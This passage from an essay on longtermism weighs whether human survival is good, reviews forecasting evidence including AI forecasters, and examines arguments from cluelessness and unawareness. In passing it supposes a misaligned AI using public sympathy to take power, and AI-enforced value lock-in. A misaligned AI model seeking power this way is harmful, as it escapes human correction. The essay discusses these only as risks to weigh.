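The correction strengthens Kruus's conclusion about strong cluelessness, since biosecurity now does worse than the health charities on all six estimates. But it overturns his more reassuring finding that very slight optimism is enough. For biosecurity to match the health charities on four estimates, a donor would need to be about 81% confident that the future will be mostly good.

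A bigger future lowers that threshold. If the future contained a thousand times as many life-years, a probability of 50.03% would be enough. But at 49.97%, the same programme would do as much harm as it would do good at 50.03%. The larger the future, the more the decision depends on differences in probability that no evidence could detect.

The model's starting point is also questionable. Kruus treats utopia and dystopia as equally likely because, he argues, every possible utopia has an equally plausible dystopian counterpart. But the considerations about animals, digital minds and aliens don't pair off in this way, so the uncertainty looks more like Greaves's complex cluelessness than the simple kind. Someone whose probabilities range from 30% to 60% has no reason to choose the one figure that makes the far future worth exactly zero. They can't conclude that the health charities do more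 good overall than preventing extinction, only that they can't rank the two.

### Why people might aim at good futures

The best argument for optimism is that many people want others to be happy, while few want suffering for its own sake. According to *Questioning the value of extinction risk reduction*, this makes extremely good futures more likely than extremely bad ones, and these extremes determine the future's expected value.

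Brauner and Grosse-Holz ask how future people's goals might relate to the goals we would have after careful reflection. Future people might want the same things, care about things we would consider neutral, or want exactly what we would want to prevent. There are far more ways for goals to differ from ours than to be exactly opposed to them, so if values drift at random, they will probably become irrelevant to ours rather than opposed. Careful reflection by future people should also bring some of their goals closer to ours.

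Indifference can do enormous harm. Farmers keep hens in cages because it makes eggs cheaper, not because they want the hens to suffer. Future people might treat digital workers the same way.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz reply that a little deliberate kindness could outweigh a lot of neglect, because minds designed to be happy would produce much more welfare than minds designed to work. Suppose they produce 100 times as much happiness per unit of resources as neglected workers produce suffering. Devoting 1% of all resources to happy minds would then make up for neglect in the other 99%. But the ratio of 100 is invented, and a small share of resources devoted to deliberate cruelty could produce suffering just as efficiently. Brauner and Grosse-Holz conclude that settling space has positive expected value on most, but not the overwhelming majority, of views that judge the future by welfare.

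### Leaving the decision to survivors

The option value argument is a more cautious defence of survival because it doesn't require predicting whether the future will be good. People who survive can study the question further and decide not to settle space if it would do harm, whereas extinction is permanent.

In the example with values of +100 and −60, suppose that survivors in some of the bad futures recognise the danger and stop expanding, which raises the value of those futures from −60 to 0. At p = 30%, survival would otherwise have an expected value of −12. It breaks even if survivors stop expanding in about 29% of the bad futures. To do so, they would need to be wise enough to see the danger, willing to give up the gains from expansion, and united enough to prevent everyone else from expanding. A single group that sent out self-copying spacecraft could override a decision made by all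 the others, as in the unilateralist's curse.

People are most likely to stop in the futures where stopping is least needed. *The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed* points out that people in a dystopia would probably lack the ability or the motivation to reflect carefully and change course. Brauner and Grosse-Holz agree, although they favour preventing extinction. When they modelled a future whose value had a 90% chance of lying between −0.9 and +0.9, the option to stop was worth only 0.07.

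Survivors might also be unable to undo what earlier people had done. *Persistent Path-Dependence* describes how a dominant government could train an AI system to enforce a constitution, give it control of the police and army, and keep copies of the original to check later versions against. A ruler could also design citizens who sincerely supported the regime and so would not want to rebel. Wise survivors could use the same methods to protect a good decision, but only if they gained power first.

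Buhler adds that the option value argument assumes that later people will be more confident than we are about whether survival is good, that they will be right, and that the good they do if survival turns out well will outweigh the harm if it turns out badly. The argument is therefore a reason to favour survival, but probably a small one, and we still have to judge what survivors will be like.

### Improving the future instead of securing it

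If nobody can tell whether survival is good, longtermists might do better to improve the futures in which people survive. Greaves and MacAskill anticipated this reply, arguing that a long-lasting civilisation will exist whether or not a lock-in by AI goes well, so work on AI can make that civilisation better even if humanity's survival is bad on average.

MacAskill makes a broader case for improving the quality of the future in *Better Futures*, though he focuses mainly on turning good futures into great ones. For illustration, he supposes that humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century and that, if it does, the future will be 10% as good as the best feasible one. Removing all risk of catastrophe would gain 20% × 10% = 2% of the best feasible value. Making every surviving future as good as possible would gain 80% × 90% = 72%, or 36 times as much. Raising the quality of the future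 from 10% to 12.5% would be as valuable as removing the risk.

These figures show how much room there is for improvement, but not how much a donor could achieve. MacAskill regards this as the strongest objection to his view. The areas he thinks are promising include preventing small groups from seizing power, giving AI good values, and setting rules for space settlement and the rights of digital minds. Many of these need international agreement, and people may resist AI rights that cost them money.

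Forethought's calculations also assume that the future has positive expected value. For someone who doubts this, improving the future has an advantage over preventing extinction. In the example, raising p from 30% to 31% does good even though survival has negative expected value at both levels.

The shift still requires comparing one future with another. A person who has no idea which kinds of civilisation are better can't say that an AI takeover would harm the far future, because the AI systems would probably build their own civilisation, which could have some value even in DiGiovanni's model. MacAskill's answer is to aim for "viatopia", a state of the world in which society can guide itself towards very good outcomes without anyone deciding now what those are. Much like the option value argument, this depends on the hope that later people will use their freedom well.

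### Whether the doubt spreads

Buhler thinks that possibilities nobody has thought of make it even less clear whether human survival is good. Buhler also objects that improving the future can't be separated from securing it, because any effort to prevent a bad lock-in will probably also substantially change the chance of extinction. For example, an agreement to share control of AI might prevent a dictatorship, but it might also make a war more or less likely. We can't tell whether that side effect is good if we don't know whether survival is good.

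How serious this is depends on the size of the side effect. Suppose there is an 80% chance of survival, and the agreement raises p by one percentage point. The direct gain is 0.8 × 0.01 × 160 = 1.28. A fall of 3.4 percentage points in the chance of survival would cancel this gain if p started at 60%, as would a rise of 12.3 points if p started at 30%. For anyone whose probabilities lie between 30% and 60%, the agreement therefore does good as long as it changes the chance of survival by less than 3.4 points in either direction.

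The doubt therefore extends to longtermist interventions that change the odds of extinction several times as much as they change the quality of the future, but not automatically to others. Treaties between great powers or a slowdown in AI development could easily fall in the first group. Laws to protect digital minds might affect extinction much less, but they could still make AI companies less competitive or AI systems harder to shut down. A defender of such laws would have to show that these side effects are small compared with the benefit, and nobody has measured either.

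Buhler makes a similar objection to helping future people through research or savings. He asks why we should think it good to make our descendants more capable if we can't tell whether it is good for them to exist. One answer is that they will probably exist anyway, and better knowledge would help them avoid mistakes that nobody wants. But greater ability would also help people with bad aims, so this answer works only if most of those who gain it use it well.

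## How far ahead the effects of an intervention can be predicted

A donor who pays for a campaign to regulate AI relies on predictions of what will happen, such as whether a law will pass, and of what difference the campaign will make. In the Manifund funding proposal *I will pay 30 superforecasters to make forecasts of long-run treatment effects*, the economist David Rhys Bernard calls these state forecasts and impact forecasts. Whether an intervention does good or harm depends on its impact, but most research has tested state forecasts. Impact forecasts are harder to score because nobody can observe whether the law would have passed without the campaign.

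### Predicting what will happen

The best-known evidence on expert forecasting is in the psychologist Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). His participants mostly made predictions one to five years ahead. Specialists struggled to do better than experts from other fields, and to beat base rates (how often such events usually happen) when predicting changes of leader, policy and economic indicators. Tetlock says his data never showed that experts do no better than chimpanzees throwing darts, although some reviewers drew that conclusion. Accuracy fell as forecasts reached further ahead, at a rate that depended on the subject.

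Tetlock also asked a few participants about the next 25 years, and could not finish scoring their answers until 2022. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. Thirteen people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 estimated how likely each of 21 countries or groups was to declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 participants also answered 40 questions about whether borders would change.

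The table shows their average Brier scores over the three time spans. A Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The last column shows the score for always forecasting the true average rate of change, which nobody could have known in advance.

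| Subject | Specialists | Other participants | Always giving the average rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear proliferation | 0.034 | 0.057 | about 0.077 |
| Borders | 0.097 | 0.092 | 0.128 |

Proliferation specialists' forecasts had less than half the error of the average-rate forecast, but specialists in border disputes did no better than anyone else. Forecast errors also grew 2.5 times as fast with time for border disputes as for proliferation.

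This is good evidence against the view that forecasting 25 years ahead is always futile, but there isn't much of it. Only four of the 1988 participants and 11 of the 1997 participants counted as proliferation specialists, and only India, Pakistan and North Korea became declared nuclear powers. Tetlock and colleagues chose things that change slowly to give the forecasters a fair chance.

In 1997, proliferation specialists gave an average probability of 11% to the use of a nuclear weapon in combat within 25 years, and the other forecasters gave 18%. The specialists scored better because no such attack happened, but a single attack would have reversed the result. For the next 100 years, the two groups gave almost the same answers, 40% and 42%, so we can learn little about the longer-term risk from who has done better so far.

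Economic forecasts seem to become unreliable over a similar period. Lunsford and West (2026), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, tested six statistical models on 136 historical series covering ten economic variables in up to 18 countries. They found that a model's uncertainty ranges could be accurate up to 25 years ahead, but not 50. Even at 25 years, an accurate range may be too wide to guide a decision.

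Few records exist for testing forecasts that look further ahead than that. Luke Muehlhauser of Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy, points out that many old forecasts are too vague to score. Some are precise, such as a 1980 forecast that the world would have 6.35 billion people in 2000, which was within 5% of the actual figure. But population changes slowly, and most of the people alive in 2000 had already been born when the forecast was made. Tarsney says in *Can we predictably improve the far future?* that accurate, non-trivial predictions looking more than a century ahead are very hard to find.

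### Forecasting AI and existential risk

The most relevant test for longtermists is the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants included experts on particular threats and superforecasters, who have excellent records in forecasting competitions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) scored the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions whose answers were known by then.

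The participants badly underestimated AI progress. On four measures, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and domain experts had given them 24.6%. In July 2025, AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of that happening by 2025, and domain experts 8.6%.

Participants made the opposite mistake about climate technology. In 2024, machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about one thirtieth of what superforecasters had expected. So a simple rule, such as always expecting technology to advance faster, would not have corrected their errors.

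Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple methods, predicting no change and extending the current trend. Combining their forecasts helped a lot, but even the median forecast did not clearly beat extending the trend.

The tournament's organisers had hoped to learn whose views on extinction to trust. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) had found that specialists were more pessimistic than superforecasters, especially about AI, and that four months of discussion hardly changed either group's views. If the better short-range forecasters had mostly been on one side, that would have been a reason to believe that side. But the Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between short-range accuracy and beliefs about long-term risks. A weak link could have gone undetected, because there were only 38 questions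 and the groups differed little in accuracy. Even so, a donor has no good reason from these results to prefer one group's estimate of extinction risk.

### Whether AI forecasters can see further

AI may now forecast about as well as the best people, at least on some tests. *AI forecasting in 2026* reported that in mid-2025, a team of professionals was still well ahead of a team of the best bots on the forecasting site Metaculus. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that AI had probably caught up with top human forecasters on the institute's own test. ForecastBench takes questions from prediction markets and from databases of things like share prices and armed conflicts. The questions are about events that haven't happened yet, so a model can't have learned the answers in training.

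Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AI models keep improving while the human scores come from a single exercise in 2024. The objection is sound, though Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' services. Its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* adds that many superforecasters think AI does well when data is plentiful and struggles with political questions where data is scarce. Dominus (2026) found in *The copier line* that none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench, human or AI, had clearly beaten the market prices they received with the questions.

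Whichever forecasters are more accurate, these results don't show that AI can forecast further into the future. A model released in 2026 can't yet have a 25-year record, and researchers can't easily create one by testing it on old questions, because its training data may include the outcomes. Better AI could make longer-range forecasts possible, but it could also make the future harder to predict by speeding up technological change.

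### Predicting what difference an action makes

Researchers can score forecasts of an intervention's impact against the results of a randomised trial. People are assigned to receive help at random, so a later difference between the groups shows what the help achieved. The accuracy of such forecasts over a few months or years is fairly encouraging. DellaVigna and Vivalt's *Forecasting Social Science* covers 53,298 forecasts about 100 research projects, 66 of which had results. The forecasters overestimated effects, but their average forecast was a good guide to which effects would be large.

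AI models can also make useful impact forecasts. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave models the plans of economic studies whose results came out after the models were trained. On 862 questions from 21 papers, the newest model, GPT-6 Astra, had a median error of 0.053 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much people vary on an outcome), compared with 0.082 for always predicting the average effect in the other papers. Most of the models also estimated their uncertainty well. Ranges meant to contain the result 80% of the time did so 75% to 83% of the time, except for the oldest model's, which did so only 65% of the time.

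Long-run effects are harder to predict. In *Forecasting Long-Run Causal Effects* (2024), Bernard and Philipp Schoenegger tested how well people do it, using 25,980 forecasts from 511 participants about seven trials. Participants saw early results, typically from about two years after a trial began, and predicted the effects after five to ten years. Experienced forecasters and academics both beat members of the public, but neither group consistently beat simple benchmarks. Teaching participants good forecasting habits or telling them more about the trial didn't help. Bernard reports on Manifund that every group was overconfident. The experienced forecasters were better than academics at judging the range of likely effects, but no better at choosing the most likely one.

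Even accurate forecasts of trial results would leave most of a longtermist's question unanswered. A trial measures chosen outcomes, such as income or school attendance, rather than the total effect on the world. Trials also test interventions that someone already expects to help. In Vivalt's sample, relatively few effects were harmful, so a forecaster could correctly predict whether most effects were good or bad by always predicting a benefit. The same approach would be wrong about half the time for interventions that are as likely to backfire as to help.

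### Effects that last for centuries

No trial has run for centuries, so economists look for old events that still seem to have effects. Between 1573 and 1812, Spain forced communities in part of Peru and Bolivia to send men to work in its mines. In 2010, the economist Melissa Dell compared places on either side of that area's old boundary and estimated that this system still lowered household consumption by about a quarter. Other economists have linked the slave trade to poverty in Africa today, and attacks on Jews during the Black Death to support for the Nazis in the same German towns.

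Some of these findings may be statistical accidents. Neighbouring places resemble each other in many ways, so treating each town as a separate piece of evidence can make a chance pattern look convincing. In 2019, the economist Morgan Kelly reanalysed 27 studies of persistence from leading journals. In most of them, random numbers that varied smoothly across the map often explained the modern outcome better than the historical cause did. His results show that high statistical significance is weak evidence when researchers ignore geography, though they don't refute every study.

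Even if the effects are real, economists discovered them by looking back, and their persistence doesn't show that anyone could have predicted them. A Spanish official in 1573 could perhaps have known that forced labour was cruel, but not how it would affect incomes four centuries later.

Bernard tried to estimate how quickly predictions of impact lose their value in a later study for Rethink Priorities. He used eight trials in poor and middle-income countries, with results up to 20 years later, and a statistical method that predicts long-run effects from early ones. Forecast errors grew gradually, roughly in a straight line. He then asked how much weight someone should give a forecast t years ahead, using the formula

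weight = V ÷ (V + N(t)),

where V is how widely the effects of such interventions vary and N(t) is the noise in the forecast, both measured as variances. With little noise the weight is close to 1, and with a lot it is close to 0.

Bernard gives two figures for when the weight falls to 10%, 561 years in his summary and 1,600 years in his introduction. He extrapolates both from 20 years of data and warns that the results are very sensitive to the shape of the line he extends.

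Taken at face value, the estimates support longtermism. If an intervention seemed to do the same amount of good every year for a million years, about 90% of its value would still come after the first century, even on the 561-year figure. But the model can't detect backfire. It assumes that forecasts are right on average and pulls uncertain ones towards zero, so a benefit may shrink but never becomes a harm. *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data* (Bernard, Lee and Wang, 2023) found that the uncorrected method underestimated benefits. Bernard could remove this average error because he knew how the trials had turned out, but nobody can do the same for effects a thousand years away.

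### Errors along a chain of causes

Forecasters who are good at judging each step of a plan can still be bad at judging its final effect. The case for an AI law might rely on four steps, each of which could have the opposite effect: a campaign makes the law more likely, the law slows AI down, slower AI lowers the risk of catastrophe, and fewer catastrophes make the far future better.

Suppose someone judges the direction of each link correctly 80% of the time, and mistakes are independent. With two links, the final sign is right if both judgements are right (0.8 × 0.8 = 64%) or if both are wrong and cancel out (0.2 × 0.2 = 4%), which makes 68%. For n links, the chance is

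0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6ⁿ.

The 0.6 is the difference between 80% and 20%. With 90% accuracy it would be 0.8.

| Number of links | Final sign right, 80% accuracy per link | Final sign right, 90% accuracy per link |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 90% |
| 2 | 68% | 82% |
| 4 | 56.5% | 70.5% |
| 10 | 50.3% | 55.4% |

Someone with precise credences can still act on a 56.5% chance that an intervention does good. If it would do either a billion units of good or a billion units of harm, its expected value is (0.565 − 0.435) × 1 billion, or about 130 million units. At 50.3%, the expected value is still about 6 million units, so even a tiny advantage seems worth having when the stakes are this large. However, at 56.5%, the expected value falls to about zero if the possible harm is only 1.3 times as large as the possible benefit.

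The skeptic says that even the 56.5% is unjustified, because nobody has a record that supports the 80%. Suppose 80% is justified for three of the links, but any figure from 45% to 80% is reasonable for the fourth. The chance that the final sign is right then ranges from 48.9% to 56.5%. If the direction of one link is unclear, the sign of the whole chain is unclear too, however well someone understands the other links.

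In principle, researchers could test such a figure against a record of results. To have a good chance of distinguishing 56.5% from 50%, they would need to know the final outcomes of about 460 comparable interventions, and for 50.3% they would need more than 200,000. They have no such outcomes for effects on the far future, so a longtermist has to defend the figure in some other way, for example by arguing that careful intuitions do at least slightly better than chance.

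The calculation makes predictions over long causal chains look unreliable, but not every plan depends on one. Mistakes may also be less independent than the calculation assumes, and an action can reach the same result by several routes. The most promising way for a longtermist to avoid the problem is to find an effect that takes only a few links to produce and then lasts on its own.

### Tarsney's model of lasting effects

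*The epistemic challenge to longtermism* (Tarsney 2023) models such an effect. In the model, an action slightly raises the chance that the world is in a better state, for instance one in which an intelligent civilisation exists, and the world then tends to stay there. The chance that the action still matters falls over time, because each year some later event might put the world in the same state whatever anyone did earlier. A second catastrophe could destroy the civilisation that the action saved, or another species could replace the one it failed to save.

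If r is the yearly chance of an event that ends an action's effects, the chance that the action still matters after t years is about e^(−rt). With r at one in 1,000, this is 37% after 1,000 years and 0.005% after 10,000.

The total depends on how much is at stake each year. If civilisation stays on Earth and produces a constant value v per year, the difference between the two states is worth v ÷ r. If it spreads through space in all directions, its annual value grows roughly with the cube of time, and the total is proportional to 1 ÷ r⁴. Halving r doubles the value of survival in the first case and multiplies it by 16 in the second.

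Tarsney compares two ways of spending $1 million. A near-term charity provides 10,000 years of healthy life. Work on existential risk has a net chance of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ of securing the better state. If civilisation stays on Earth and produces six billion years of healthy life each year, the second option is better when

2 × 10⁻¹⁴ × 6 × 10⁹ ÷ r > 10,000,

so r has to be below about one in 80 million per year. If civilisation spreads through space, r only has to be below about one in 7,400.

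Nobody knows r, the yearly probability of an event that cancels the intervention's effect, and in an expected value calculation this uncertainty favours longtermism. Suppose someone gives a 99% chance that r is one in 1,000 and a 1% chance that it is one in 100,000. The lower rate then contributes about half of the expected value if civilisation stays on Earth, and about a million times as much as the higher rate if civilisation keeps spreading through space. Tarsney concludes that the case for longtermism looks robust for people who simply maximise expected value, but that on some reasonable views it depends on minuscule probabilities of astronomical payoffs.

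Tarsney's model addresses the worry that an intervention's effects will fade, but not the worry that it will backfire, because Tarsney assumes a positive net chance of securing the better state. Greaves and MacAskill's reply to the washing-out hypothesis has the same limitation.

### If the decisive moment is close

Longtermists who expect powerful AI soon can argue that they don't need to see far ahead. If AI systems or their owners might lock in civilisation's values within ten years, an intervention only has to improve the odds of a good outcome at that point, because the locked-in values would then persist. In the chain calculation, replacing ten links with two would raise the chance of correctly predicting whether the intervention helps or harms from 50.3% to 68%.

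This is a strong argument, since ten years is well within the range of the forecasts that Tetlock scored. But counting years may be misleading, because if AI compressed a century of research and politics into a decade, predicting that decade could be as hard as predicting a normal century. The 2022 tournament is a bad sign, because its participants did worst on AI progress when forecasting only about three years ahead.

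Millner and Heyen (2020), in *Prediction*, argue that short-range predictions can partly substitute for long-range ones when people can adjust their plans as they learn. For example, a government that builds sea walls can raise them if the sea rises faster than expected. After a lock-in, people can't make such adjustments, so they have to get their plans right beforehand. They also have to judge which locked-in future would be better, which is no easier when the lock-in is near.

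### Whether skill at politics carries over to the unfamiliar

Superforecasters have some skills that work across subjects. In the 2022 tournament, they were about as accurate as domain experts on technical questions outside their own fields, and both groups did far better than educated members of the public. Starting from base rates, avoiding overconfidence and combining many judgements probably help with almost any question.

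But forecasting skill can fail to carry over even between closely related subjects. In Tetlock's 25-year study, expertise helped in predicting nuclear proliferation but not changes to borders, although both are standard topics in international relations. Proliferation may be easier to predict because there are often clues years in advance, such as reactors, enrichment plants and hostile neighbours. Experts can learn from each new case which clues matter.

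Superintelligent AI, space settlement and digital minds have no precedents, so there is no base rate for an outcome such as lock-in by AI. The simple rules that did well in the tournament would predict that nothing like it will ever happen. Forecasters can use a base rate from wars, revolutions or earlier technologies, but the forecast then depends on which comparison they choose, and forecasters' record in geopolitics doesn't show that they choose well.

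More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030, and the Forecasting Research Institute plans to check whether people who forecast well five to eight years ahead share a view of existential risk. If they do, donors will have a better reason to trust some estimates of the risk than others. But those are still forecasts of the state of the world, and someone could be right about the size of a risk and wrong about whether a particular project reduces it.

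## From the cases to every intervention: the argument from unawareness

AI safety research, biodefence, nuclear policy and the other main longtermist projects could all plausibly cause harm. The table compares eight of them. The last column shows whether the doubt is about the goal (outcome robustness) or the means (implementation robustness).

| Intervention | Pathway to harm | Evidence | Can people reverse the harm? | Goal or means |
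|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training AI with human feedback | Useful products speed up AI development | Good for some speed-up, poor for its size | No | Means |
| Pausing AI development | Less careful developers take the lead | Mostly argument | Only if careful ones can catch up | Means |
| Warning about biological weapons | Attackers take an interest | An al-Qaeda memo | No | Means |
| Biodefence research | Accidents and malicious insiders | The anthrax letters of 2001 | Not if a contagious germ escapes | Means |
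| Missile defence | Rivals build more weapons | Suggestive, but rivals had other motives | Slowly, by treaty | Means |
| Bombing a reactor | The government continues in secret | Iraqi sources on Osirak | Only by further force or inspections | Means |
| Warning about powerful AI | Listeners start AI companies | The founders' emails | No | Means |
| Preventing human extinction | The future holds more bad than good | Argument only | Only if survivors notice and can stop | Goal |

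Several of these harms happen because other people react. Rivals build missiles to overwhelm a shield, and a government that loses a reactor hides its next attempt. Information also reaches the wrong people, as when attackers learn from a warning what defenders fear most. A project that reduces one risk may increase another, as a pause does if it puts a careless company in the lead. The philosopher Joe Roussos, who has studied this problem with Karim Jebari, thinks side effects are especially serious for work on existential risk. Many existential risks are so improbable that even an unlikely side effect can be more probable than the disaster.

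The cases differ most in the quality of their evidence. The evidence is best where the harm came soon and investigators could trace it, as with the anthrax letters, and worst for the doubt about human survival, which matters most to a longtermist.

The table can't show how often interventions backfire, because it lists only projects for which critics had already found a pathway to harm. A list that began with smallpox eradication and seat belts would look very different. To extend the doubt to every intervention, a skeptic needs a reason that applies to all of them.

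Friederich (2025), in *Causation, Cluelessness, and the Long Term*, distinguishes two kinds of cause. A sensitive cause produces its effect only if countless other things also happen, as when someone helps an old lady across the road and thereby affects which children exist. An insensitive cause, such as flicking a light switch, works in a wide range of circumstances. We usually have no reason to expect a sensitive cause to do more harm than good. But anyone trying to improve the far future needs insensitive causes, and these can also do harm in many circumstances. Friederich concludes that serious attempts to shape the far future are prone to backfire. That is a reason for caution about all such attempts, though some could still be good on balance.

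### Three premises

DiGiovanni goes further and argues that nobody can rank any two actions by their total consequences. He restated his argument in 2026 for an essay competition that invited people to criticise it. The argument is about preferring one action to another on impartial altruistic grounds, which means because of its possible consequences for everyone, wherever and whenever they live. It has three premises.

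1. Normative: to justify preferring A to B on these grounds, it isn't enough that A seems like the sort of thing that helps. We need reason to expect that an idealised version of ourselves, able to add up all the possible consequences of both, would give A the higher expected value.
2. Conceptual: if our understanding of the consequences is too coarse, we have no grounds for expecting this idealised self to value A more than B, less than B or exactly as much. A and B are then incomparable.
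3. Empirical: because of unawareness, our understanding of any two actions is that coarse.

If all three are true, nobody has sufficient impartial reason to prefer any action to any other. This includes doing nothing, so the argument doesn't favour inaction. It also doesn't affect other reasons for acting, such as honesty or compassion for people nearby.

Some critics reject the conceptual premise because they think a best guess is enough, and others reject the normative premise because they think an agent can choose without comparing total consequences. The empirical premise is the one that extends doubts about particular projects to all of them.

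DiGiovanni has to explain why the same reasoning doesn't make everyday decisions impossible. Someone about to eat a sandwich may also have overlooked some way it could kill them. But they understand food well enough to think this very unlikely, and they have eaten thousands of sandwiches safely. DiGiovanni thinks we have neither reassurance about the far future. Nobody understands how superintelligent AI systems would settle their values or how civilisations in space would treat one another, and nobody has a record of influencing either successfully. He considers our understanding too coarse to compare two actions when their ranking depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the missing details.

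By this test, decisions about sandwiches and decisions about the far future differ only in degree. The test is sensible, but people have to judge for themselves which choices are arbitrary.

### What the argument doesn't claim

Several competition entries criticised claims that DiGiovanni doesn't make. One pointed out that an idealised self might calculate how a coin will land, but we should still give each side a probability of one half. DiGiovanni agrees that we don't need to know what the idealised self would conclude, since a rough expectation is enough. If we have exactly as much reason to think the idealised self would value a bet at +10 as at −10, and likewise for every other amount, we should expect it to value the bet at zero.

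DiGiovanni claims that we have positive grounds to expect important considerations both for and against a project that we haven't thought of or understand only in outline, and that we can't tell which side outweighs the other. Other critics took him to mean instead that a project is unjustified whenever some unknown objection to it might exist. That would be a bad argument, because some unknown objection might exist to anything.

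He also accepts that there are impartial reasons to give to an effective charity. His claim is about the balance of reasons, so a critic who points to a benefit, even a large and well-documented one, still has to show that it outweighs the other considerations.

### What the catch-all contains

The catch-all stands for everything one hasn't thought of, and DiGiovanni uses a campaign for the welfare of digital minds to illustrate how hard it is to value. Suppose a campaigner realises that the campaign could help a misaligned AI take power by making people sympathise with the AI. This is a reason against the campaign, and it is also evidence about what else the campaigner may have missed. There may be many more such dangers, or this may have been the worst of them.

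To update correctly, the campaigner would need to know how likely this discovery was if the remaining possibilities were mostly bad, and how likely it was if they were mostly good. The campaigner has no obvious way to estimate either probability.

One could try to avoid the catch-all by dividing the future into categories that cover every possibility. For example, alignment either succeeds or fails, and power ends up either in one group's hands or in several. But these categories are coarse, like those in DiGiovanni's four-outcome model. A category such as "alignment succeeds and several groups share power" would include both wonderful and dreadful worlds. Adding more yes-or-no questions helps only slowly, and ten of them already produce 1,024 categories, more than anyone could evaluate carefully.

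DiGiovanni therefore thinks the problem would remain even if we ignored every possibility we haven't thought of. This is one of the stronger parts of his case, because it relies only on possibilities longtermists already discuss.

### Whether unknown effects cancel out

A common reply is that unknown effects are as likely to be good as bad, so they cancel out and we can base our decisions on the effects we know about. MacAskill has said this about how our actions change who is born over the coming millennia, and he is probably right about that case because it involves only simple cluelessness.

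DiGiovanni denies that the reply works for the catch-all. Suppose the digital minds campaigner first assumes that the unknown effects of campaigning and of not campaigning are equally good. The discovery about misaligned AI gives the campaigner a reason to be more pessimistic about the effects that remain unknown, because they may include similar dangers, but also a reason to be more optimistic, because one danger is no longer among them. It would be a remarkable coincidence if these reasons were equally strong, so the campaigner can no longer assume that the unknown effects are equally good.

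DiGiovanni argues that someone who accepts this can't simply make a new estimate and act on it, because the evidence supports revising the estimate in several directions and doesn't determine how far to move in any of them.

DiGiovanni makes a strong case against treating the unknown effects as exactly zero, but it doesn't follow that they are large enough to change a decision. If the known effects of a project are worth +5 and every reasonable estimate of the unknown effects lies between −1 and +1, the project does good on every estimate. His argument needs the range of estimates for the unknown effects to be wide enough that they could outweigh the known ones, and broken symmetry alone doesn't make it that wide.

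### Whether the known considerations are a fair sample

A more modest reply is to treat the considerations we know about as a sample of all those that exist. If most of the known ones favour a project, most of the unknown ones probably do too.

Suppose there are 50 equally weighty considerations about a project, and people have found ten of them, six in favour and four against. What this implies about all 50 depends on which kind is easier to notice.

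| What people notice more easily | Estimated number in favour | Estimated number against | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable considerations, by a factor of two | 21.4 | 28.6 | −7.1 |
| Neither | 30 | 20 | +10 |
| Unfavourable considerations, by a factor of two | 37.5 | 12.5 | +25 |

There are reasons to suspect bias in both directions. People who work on a project may overlook objections to it. People also tend to think of what interests them or their friends discuss, and a movement's founders influence which questions its members ask. Buhler mentions that people tend to judge harmful actions more harshly than harmful omissions, which could make reasons for doing nothing easier to notice. But the history of technology may suggest that unforeseen harms tend to outweigh unforeseen benefits.

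DiGiovanni is right that we can't assume these biases cancel out just because we don't know which is stronger, but the size of the bias matters too. In the example, the project looks harmful only if people notice favourable considerations more than 1.5 times as easily as unfavourable ones. If nine of the ten known considerations were favourable, people would have to notice favourable ones more than nine times as easily. So the fair-sample reply is weak when the known considerations are closely balanced, as they are for a pause in AI development, but much stronger when they nearly all point the same way.

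The example also makes the reply look safer than it is by giving every consideration the same weight. A single discovery about the far future could outweigh all the considerations people knew before.

### Discoveries that reversed a verdict

DiGiovanni argues mainly from past discoveries that unknown considerations can be this important. Greaves and MacAskill illustrate the problem themselves with longtermists in the Middle Ages, who would probably have missed the enormous benefits of science and might have tried to improve the future by spreading Christianity, perhaps violently. DiGiovanni infers that we are probably missing something equally important.

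New discoveries can also change which effects seem to matter most. Someone may begin by trying to reduce poverty, then learn that farmed animals outnumber people, that wild animals outnumber farmed ones, and that future beings could outnumber them all. Each discovery can make the effects considered before it look trivial, and it would be odd to assume that no more such discoveries remain.

West, who disputes DiGiovanni's account of how warnings about AI backfired, asked him for the clearest case in which a new consideration reversed a confident verdict. DiGiovanni suggested campaigns against eating beef. They seem good for animals until one considers that people may eat chicken instead, and it takes many chickens to provide as much meat as one cow. West replied that he had probably read about this in a 2007 post, perhaps before he had come across effective altruism. West sees this, like the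 danger of warning about AI, as a misjudged risk rather than an unknown one.

DiGiovanni accepts that equally clear examples are harder to find among longtermist causes because, he says, most longtermists were never confident enough about the far future to hold a firm verdict that a discovery could overturn. This may be true, but the induction still relies mostly on examples from other causes and from people who lived centuries ago.

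Even a long record of reversals would not be enough to establish incomparability. Suppose four major discoveries are still to come, and each independently has a 20% chance of reversing the current verdict. As with the chain of four causes, the present verdict would still have a 56.5% chance of being right. As long as each discovery is more likely to leave the verdict unchanged than to reverse it, the present verdict would remain more likely right than wrong after any number of them. DiGiovanni therefore also needs the premise that we can't put even rough limits on how likely the reversals are or how much they would matter. The historical examples make that premise more plausible, but they don't establish it.

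### What worked in 1800

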